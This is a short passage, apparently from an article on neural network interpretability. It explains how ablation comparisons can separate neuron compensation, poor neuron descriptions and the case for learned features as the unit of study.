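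Researchers can distinguish these explanations by changing what they remove and how they choose it. If removing a neuron has no effect alone but does when others with similar output weights are also removed, the others were compensating. If removing neurons chosen by their measured activations affects the output and removing those chosen by their descriptions does not, the problem is the descriptions. The case for studying a unit other than the neuron is strongest when removing even well-chosen groups of neurons has little effect on the output, but changing a learned feature for the same concept does affect it. For most of the neurons in these surveys, nobody has yet made all three comparisons.
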